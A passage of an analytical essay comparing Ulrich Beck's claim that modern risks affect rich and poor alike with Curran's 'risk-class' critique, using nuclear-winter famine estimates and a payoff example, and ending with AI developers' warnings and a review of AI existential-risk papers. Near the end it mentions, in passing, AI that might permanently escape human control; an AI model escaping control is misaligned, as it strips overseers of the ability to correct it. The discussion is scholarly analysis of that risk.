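Wealth can become more important even when nobody's wealth changes. In an invented example, ten households live in a town with five houses on a hill, where the air is clean, and five in a valley, where it is polluted. If the valley air shortens a person's life by only a day, few people will pay much extra to live on the hill. If it shortens a life by five years, rents on the hill rise and the five richest households end up there. Nobody's income has changed, but the small gap in wealth between the fifth-richest household and the sixth now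 means a difference of five years of life. If the air gets twice as bad, the difference may be ten years.

In this example, the sixth household is in the valley partly because the fifth outbid it. Beck had contrasted wealth, which owners keep from others, with affliction, which takes nothing from anyone else. Curran's mechanism shows that this contrast leaves out safety, which is often scarce even when danger is abundant. People can buy safety, own it and exclude others from it, so the logic of wealth distribution applies to it.

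Wealth can buy safety only if some places or products are noticeably safer than others and people know which ones. People won't pay more to live on the hill, for example, if nobody has measured the air. Curran's argument is not a general law either, since richer Americans' spending exposed them to more mercury. If the whole town becomes equally dangerous, wealth buys no protection, and Beck is right. Beck and Curran therefore disagree mostly about how many hazards are still worse in some places or products than in others, which researchers could investigate for each hazard.

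Curran uses the term risk-class for groups defined by how far their resources let them escape dangers. In *Risk Mismatches and Inequalities* (2021), he also considers who gains, comparing a group's share of the benefits from producing a risk with its share of the damage. Mining, quarrying, oil and gas provided about 1.1 percent of jobs in Canada, but the share of the top 1 percent of earners who worked in these industries rose from 2.5 percent in 1991 to 7.1 percent in 2011. If these earners bear less than their share of the damage from climate change, they have what Curran calls an advantageous risk mismatch.

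Risk-class is hard to measure. There is no common unit for adding up a person's flood risk, cancer risk and risk of losing a pension, and Curran concedes that he cannot yet say where one risk-class ends and the next begins. The income figures show who benefits from oil, which is easier to measure than who bears the risks. Risk-class is a useful way to pose the question, but it doesn't yet sort a population into groups as income brackets do.

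### What Beck replied

Beck answered his critics several times. In 2007 the sociologist Will Atkinson attacked Beck's view that class no longer shaped people's lives, and Beck responded the same year with "Beyond class and nation". He argued that sociologists were wrong to study inequality mainly within single countries, because they overlooked, among other things, the unequal distribution of global risks. Two years later, Horváth notes, he distinguished countries that export risk from countries that receive it.

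This point about borders is sensible, but it does little to support the original slogan. If some countries pass their dangers on to others, those dangers are distributed unequally on a larger scale than class theorists had supposed.

In *Climate for Change, or How to Create a Green Modernity?*, Beck (2010) wrote that climate change "is both hierarchical and democratic". On the hierarchical side, he wrote that it threatens the poorest people of the Sahel, who did least to cause it. He made vulnerability a central category because some groups can absorb a flood while others see their social order collapse. He also cited Hurricane Katrina, which he said had swept away the houses of the poor. On the democratic side, he repeated that the greater the threat to the planet, the less even the wealthiest can avoid it.

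The two halves are compatible if "democratic" means only that nobody can count on being spared. But Beck went further, writing that climate change makes existing inequalities worse and "simultaneously dissolves them". His only reason for saying it dissolves them is that the rich will not escape entirely, which isn't enough, because a rich person can lose some safety while a poor one loses far more.

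By the time Beck (2013) replied to Curran in *Risk, class, crisis, hazards and cosmopolitan solidarity/risk community*, he was calling the slogan a "metaphor", and he slightly misquoted it as "Hunger is hierarchical, smog is democratic". He welcomed Curran's argument as an important step that might help at the national level, but said "class" was "too soft a category" for the inequality that global risks produce. He argued that class theorists could imagine only one alternative to the persistence of classes, which was that inequality was shrinking. He insisted that inequality was instead becoming more radical.

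Beck's best example is the financial crisis that followed the collapse of the bank Lehman Brothers in 2008. Governments took over the big banks' risks and passed the cost on to pensioners through austerity, while debtor and lender countries fought over who should pay. Beck argued that nobody can reduce this to a class conflict within one country. That seems right, but Curran's comparison of gains and damage also works across borders. Curran had also made finance one of his main cases, arguing that senior bankers profited from risks whose consequences fell on others.

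Beck also complained that Curran looked only at the life chances of individuals and neglected risks to whole systems, such as the state or the financial order. This is a real limit of Curran's argument, but the complaint leaves open who suffers when a system fails. The case of Beck's pensioners suggests that this often depends on money.

He also claimed that the major risk events of recent decades, including Chernobyl, the financial crisis and climate change, had been inconceivable before they happened. This is untrue of climate change, which scientists had predicted for decades.

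In these replies, Beck defended part of his 1986 claim and replaced the rest. He still held that the powerful have no secure exemption from risk, and the evidence on air and chemicals gives him some support. He also still rejected class as the main category, but for a new reason. In 1986 he argued that the growth of modernization risks would "relativize" social differences. By 2013 he had reversed this view, arguing that the great risk events bring "a dramatic radicalization of social inequality".

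Curran (2018), in *Beck's creative challenge to class analysis*, calls Beck's later position a "partial acknowledgement" of unequal risk, which is about right. The 1986 chapter had already described an attraction between extreme poverty and extreme risk, but as a warning against taking the levelling claim too far. By 2013, Beck had made that attraction his main point.

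## Would a global technological catastrophe threaten everyone equally?

Beck's example of a danger that would spare nobody was a nuclear world war, which he said "also destroys the aggressor". In *On the Logic of Wealth Distribution and Risk Distribution*, he compares the Earth to an ejector seat that no longer distinguishes between rich and poor, black and white, north and south or east and west. (The image is puzzling in English, since an ejector seat saves the pilot. Beck presumably wrote *Schleudersitz*, which in German can also mean a precarious position.)

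Nuclear war is the only case in the chapter where all of humanity shares the same fate, but Beck saw a problem with using it as an example of the boomerang effect. The effect would exist only once the war happened, and by then, he wrote, "nothing exists any more", so nobody would be left to observe that everyone had suffered alike. He therefore returned to ecological damage, which already costs the wealthy money and harms the health of the powerful.

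### What could be equal and what could not

If a war killed everyone, the outcome would be the same for rich and poor, though a child would lose more years of life than an eighty-year-old. But people could be unequal in three other ways. Some might be more likely to survive a catastrophe that fell short of extinction. Some would have gained more beforehand from the technology that caused it. And very few would have had any say in whether to take the risk.

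Beck's point about the ejector seat applies only to total destruction, so it matters how likely that is. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, considers it unlikely that a nuclear war would cause extinction directly. It notes that the world's arsenals have shrunk from more than 70,000 warheads in the 1980s, when Beck was writing, to about 12,500. If some people would probably survive a war, who they would be is a question about how risk is distributed.

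### Famine after a nuclear war

Most deaths in a large nuclear war might come from hunger. Smoke from burning cities would rise into the upper atmosphere, spread around the world and block sunlight for years. In 2022 a team of climate, crop and fisheries researchers estimated how much food each country would have in the second year after such a war. They ran a climate model with different amounts of soot and used the resulting temperature, rain and sunlight to simulate harvests and fish catches. They assumed that international food trade would stop, people would have eaten all stored food in the first year, and half of the grain now fed to animals would go to people.

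| War | Weapons | Soot (million tonnes) | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, smallest case | 100 | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, largest case | 500 | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States, its allies and Russia | 4,400 | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The last two columns overlap, because the famine estimate uses the whole population of 2010, including people the bombs would already have killed. Even so, the largest war would leave roughly a billion of the 6.7 billion people alive.

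The differences between countries partly support Beck. This is how much the food supply would change from its 2010 level:

| | After the largest India–Pakistan war | After a war between the United States and Russia |
|---|---|---|
| India | −18% | −65% |
| Pakistan | −16% | −84% |
| United States | −79% | −99% |
| Russia | −89% | −99% |
| United Kingdom | −72% | −94% |
| France | +11% | −99% |
| World | −37% | −77% |

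A war between the United States and Russia would cost both countries nearly all their food, which is more than the world as a whole would lose. That fits the boomerang effect very well. A war between India and Pakistan would not fit it nearly as well. Americans and Russians would lose far more of their food than the two countries that fought, because the cooling does the most damage at high northern latitudes. India and Pakistan would suffer the bombs themselves, but most of the famine would be somewhere else. (France comes out ahead partly because people would eat grain that now goes to animals.)

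Hunger would therefore depend much more on a country's latitude than on its income or its responsibility for the war. The model gives little information about rich and poor people within a country, because it assumes that each country would use its food to keep as many people alive as possible. But if the world's remaining food after the largest war were shared equally, each person would get about 650 kilocalories a day and everyone would starve, so some people could survive only if others got nothing. Who ate would probably depend on money, political office or weapons, and the researchers expected unequal distribution both between and within countries.

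Wealth could also help whole countries. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) says the United States is probably one of the countries best able to produce food without farming, because it has diversified industry and much more stored food per person than most. The famine model leaves out such substitutes for farming, so it may exaggerate how badly Americans would do compared with people in poorer countries.

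Geography can still matter more than wealth. The University of Otago lists five island nations that could probably feed themselves even in an extreme nuclear winter: New Zealand, Australia, Iceland, Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands. The last two are not rich. But food alone might not be enough. Boyd and Wilson (2022), in *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sun-reducing catastrophes*, warn that New Zealand has a precarious energy supply and cannot make some essential components. Without trade, its society could break down quickly.

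Beck's "black and white" is also literally wrong, because some of the harm from a nuclear war would depend on skin colour. Soot damages the ozone layer, which lets in more ultraviolet light, and very dark skin needs five or six times as much ultraviolet light to burn as very light skin. Xu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation*, estimate that a small war between India and Pakistan would cause up to 75,000 extra deaths from skin cancer over a century, far fewer than the famine would cause. After a war between the United States and Russia, skin cancer deaths would fall because the soot would block so much sunlight at first.

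All these numbers depend on how much soot reaches the upper atmosphere, which modelling teams disagree about. *Extinction of the human species* cites a rival group that expects less soot and a milder outcome. The Arms Control Association's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* argues that scientists at American nuclear weapons institutions have played down the danger, and that their employers' interests have shaped their judgment. Beck would have recognized this kind of dispute between experts, but where the scientists work doesn't show whose soot estimate is right.

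The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review for the US Congress, did no modelling of its own. It found that uncertainty builds up at every step from the explosion to the effects on society. Its largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half the number used in the war that leaves 5.3 billion people without food. It concluded that the consequences would depend strongly on existing weaknesses in health and society, and called for research on how inequalities affect harm and recovery. This uncertainty makes the death estimates shaky, but a less severe war would leave more survivors, and so more scope for inequality among them.

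### Does shared danger restrain the people who create it?

*Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015) reports the argument that a superpower that fired its whole nuclear arsenal would perish in the resulting nuclear winter even if nobody retaliated. On this argument, "self-assured destruction" has replaced mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that each side holds back because the other would retaliate.

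Leaders seem to have noticed the danger to themselves. In 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But nuclear arsenals peaked in the same decade. Although fear of destruction may have kept governments from using the weapons, they still built tens of thousands, any of which could go off through accident or misjudgment.

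A simple illustration, not Beck's own, helps explain why people might go on producing a danger that threatens them as much as anyone else. Suppose a project exposes each of 1,000 people to a 5 percent chance of losing 100, an expected loss of 5. The person who decides on the project gains 10 and comes out 5 ahead. The other 999 gain 1 each and come out 4 behind. The group is 3,991 worse off overall, but the decider still has a reason to go ahead.

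Like the director of the pesticide company, the decider bears only a tiny share of the total harm, here one thousandth. The decider would have a reason to stop only if they also bore other people's losses, for instance by paying compensation.

Beck expected such advantages to "melt away" as the danger grew. In the illustration, this happens when the risk rises above 10 percent, because the decider then expects to lose more than 10. The other 999 expect to lose more than they gain at any risk above 1 percent. Between 1 and 10 percent, the decider wants to continue, but everybody else would be better off if the project stopped. If the decider could buy a shelter that halved their own loss, they would want to continue until the risk reached 20 percent.

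Competition can remove the limit. If a rival will carry out the same project when the decider gives it up, the danger is the same either way, and giving up only reduces the decider's gain from 10 to 1. At a risk of 50 percent, the decider expects to lose 40 by going ahead and 49 by letting the rival do it.

Real people may stop sooner because they value their lives above any gain or care about what happens to the other 999. They may also convince themselves that the risk is lower. But when a rival is sure to go ahead, even someone terrified of the outcome has no selfish reason to stop alone.

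If there is no rival, the 999 could solve the problem by offering the decider 6 to abandon the project. This would cost each of them less than 0.01 and save each an expected loss of 4, but they would first have to find one another, agree and collect the money.

### Communities of danger

Beck hoped that common danger would create common interests across borders. He thought class societies could organize themselves as national states, but that risk societies bring about "communities of danger" that only the United Nations could ultimately encompass. He argued that just as people in the nineteenth century had to submit to industrial work or face economic ruin, people now have to learn to sit down together and agree on solutions to dangers that cross every border. This made a world society, in his words, "a little more real or at least more urgent".

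The second half of that phrase is much easier to defend than the first, because people can need an agreement without reaching one. Beck acknowledged this, calling the political strength of such communities an "open question" and writing that the one created by stored nuclear weapons still had to prove itself.

Beck argued that parties, unions and business associations each have their own supporters and opponents, and get results by playing groups off against each other. When a danger threatens everyone, they have no group to represent against another. Nineteenth-century theorists could look to the working class to change society, but Beck asked whether "everyone" could be a political subject at all. Workers could also strike, whereas the possible victims of a nuclear war have nothing comparable to withhold.

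Beck suspected that people might be less likely to act against a danger that threatens everyone equally. Where there is no escape, he wrote, people ultimately no longer want to think about the danger, and they may look for scapegoats instead. An endnote in the English edition calls this part of the argument incomplete because it ignores how conflicts over risk can become political.

The history of nuclear weapons gives Beck some support. Fear seems to have helped bring about agreements, though it hasn't been enough to keep them in force. The National Academies credit public concern with spurring diplomatic efforts to limit the weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty with helping to restrain the growth of stockpiles. According to Xu and colleagues, the world's total has fallen since 1986, the year Beck's book appeared. But the decline levelled off about fifteen years ago, and *Extinction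 of the human species* lists the failure to renew treaties such as New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, as a reason for concern.

### Artificial intelligence and its developers

Beck died in 2015, and this chapter does not discuss artificial intelligence (AI), so any application of its argument to AI is someone else's. He came closest when he named microelectronics, along with the chemical industry, reactors and genetic technology, as marking a stage at which risks grow unseen while people concentrate on wealth.

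Baş (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Human and Society*, applies the theory to AI under four headings. "Technological hegemony" means that people may come under the control of a tool they made. Under "reflexive modernization", Beck's term for modern society having to deal with its own consequences, Baş calls for greater public awareness of AI's dangers. Under "unpredictability", Baş says nobody knows how AI will change the work of doctors, teachers, bankers or religious officials. "Manufactured uncertainty" means that the doubts about AI come from scientific progress itself.

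Baş, who works on the sociology of religion in Ankara, explains Beck's idea that modern people endanger themselves with their own inventions. But he mostly writes about "man" or "humanity" as both the maker and the victim of AI. This repeats a shift in Beck's account of the boomerang effect, from the people who produce risks to everyone. A teacher replaced by AI usually did not build the system, and the company that built it may be prospering. Baş mentions the tension Beck describes between those who profit from risk and those it harms, but he doesn't use it to ask who gains or loses from AI.

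AI developers are a better test of whether shared danger restrains producers. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, warned in an essay that AI could cripple large parts of the internet or help bioterrorists, and he called on the US government to steer AI research. Reinboth's *Die seltsamen Warnungen der KI-Bosse, verständlich erklärt* reports that Elon Musk of SpaceX, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI, whose companies also build AI, agreed with him. *KI*, an article from the Austrian Academy of Sciences (ÖAW), says that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have warned of the end of humanity, which would include them.

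Some observers conclude that the warnings are insincere. *Warum warnen ausgerechnet KI-Konzerne vor der Apokalypse?* (Stoppel, 2026) reports that critics suspect the warnings are calculated and have little to do with genuine concern. In the opinion column *Aufgeschobene Apokalypse*, Bretschneider (2026) jokes that saving humanity comes right after staying ahead of China, leading the market and going public at a valuation of billions.

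Building AI while calling for regulation does not show whether a developer sincerely fears the technology. A developer who did fear it might expect rivals to build it anyway. Stopping alone would then give up the gains and leave most of the danger in place, so it would make sense to carry on while asking the government to slow everyone down. A developer who did not fear AI might issue the same warnings and ask for the same rules, because warnings attract attention and rules can burden smaller competitors. Accepting a binding limit that hurt the company more than its rivals would be better evidence of sincerity than another warning.

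A suspicious motive doesn't make the danger unreal, either. In *Verlangsamte KI-Forschung nötig?*, a collection of researchers' statements on Amodei's proposal, Hagendorff, Hennig and colleagues (2026) describe the risks as real but hard to measure, and they support regulation and testing.

The two dangers Reinboth reports from the essay, a failure of the internet and a biological attack, would probably leave most people alive. People with savings, access to hospitals and somewhere safe to go would have a better chance of coming through either one. As with nuclear war, everyone would share the same fate only in the worst case, and lesser catastrophes could affect people very unequally.

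Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) object to the focus on the worst case. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently escapes human control. Almost none of the papers considered the money, chips, companies and politics that AI depends on. Most treated AI as an independent agent that simply becomes more capable. Only one dealt explicitly with the interests and power of the big technology companies.

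Bareis and colleagues cite critics who point to the unequal harms that AI is already doing. A few companies gain monopoly power, societies come to depend on privately owned infrastructure, and police use AI against vulnerable groups. Talk of a threat to "humanity" can hide the fact that some people own the systems while others are their targets. Beck made a similar complaint about official reports that called lead harmless "on average".

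The review is persuasive about what the papers leave out, but less so as a reason to doubt the danger, because a paper can ignore company power and still be right that AI might escape control. The search also ended in September 2024, so it missed two years of rapid progress in AI.

Bareis and colleagues also argue that attention is limited, so concern about one future inevitably takes resources from other problems. They don't measure this, and one of their own examples suggests that it isn't always true. A Californian bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, used the language of catastrophic risk. It would have required safety tests, created an oversight board and made big technology companies legally liable, which would have limited the corporate power that worries these critics.
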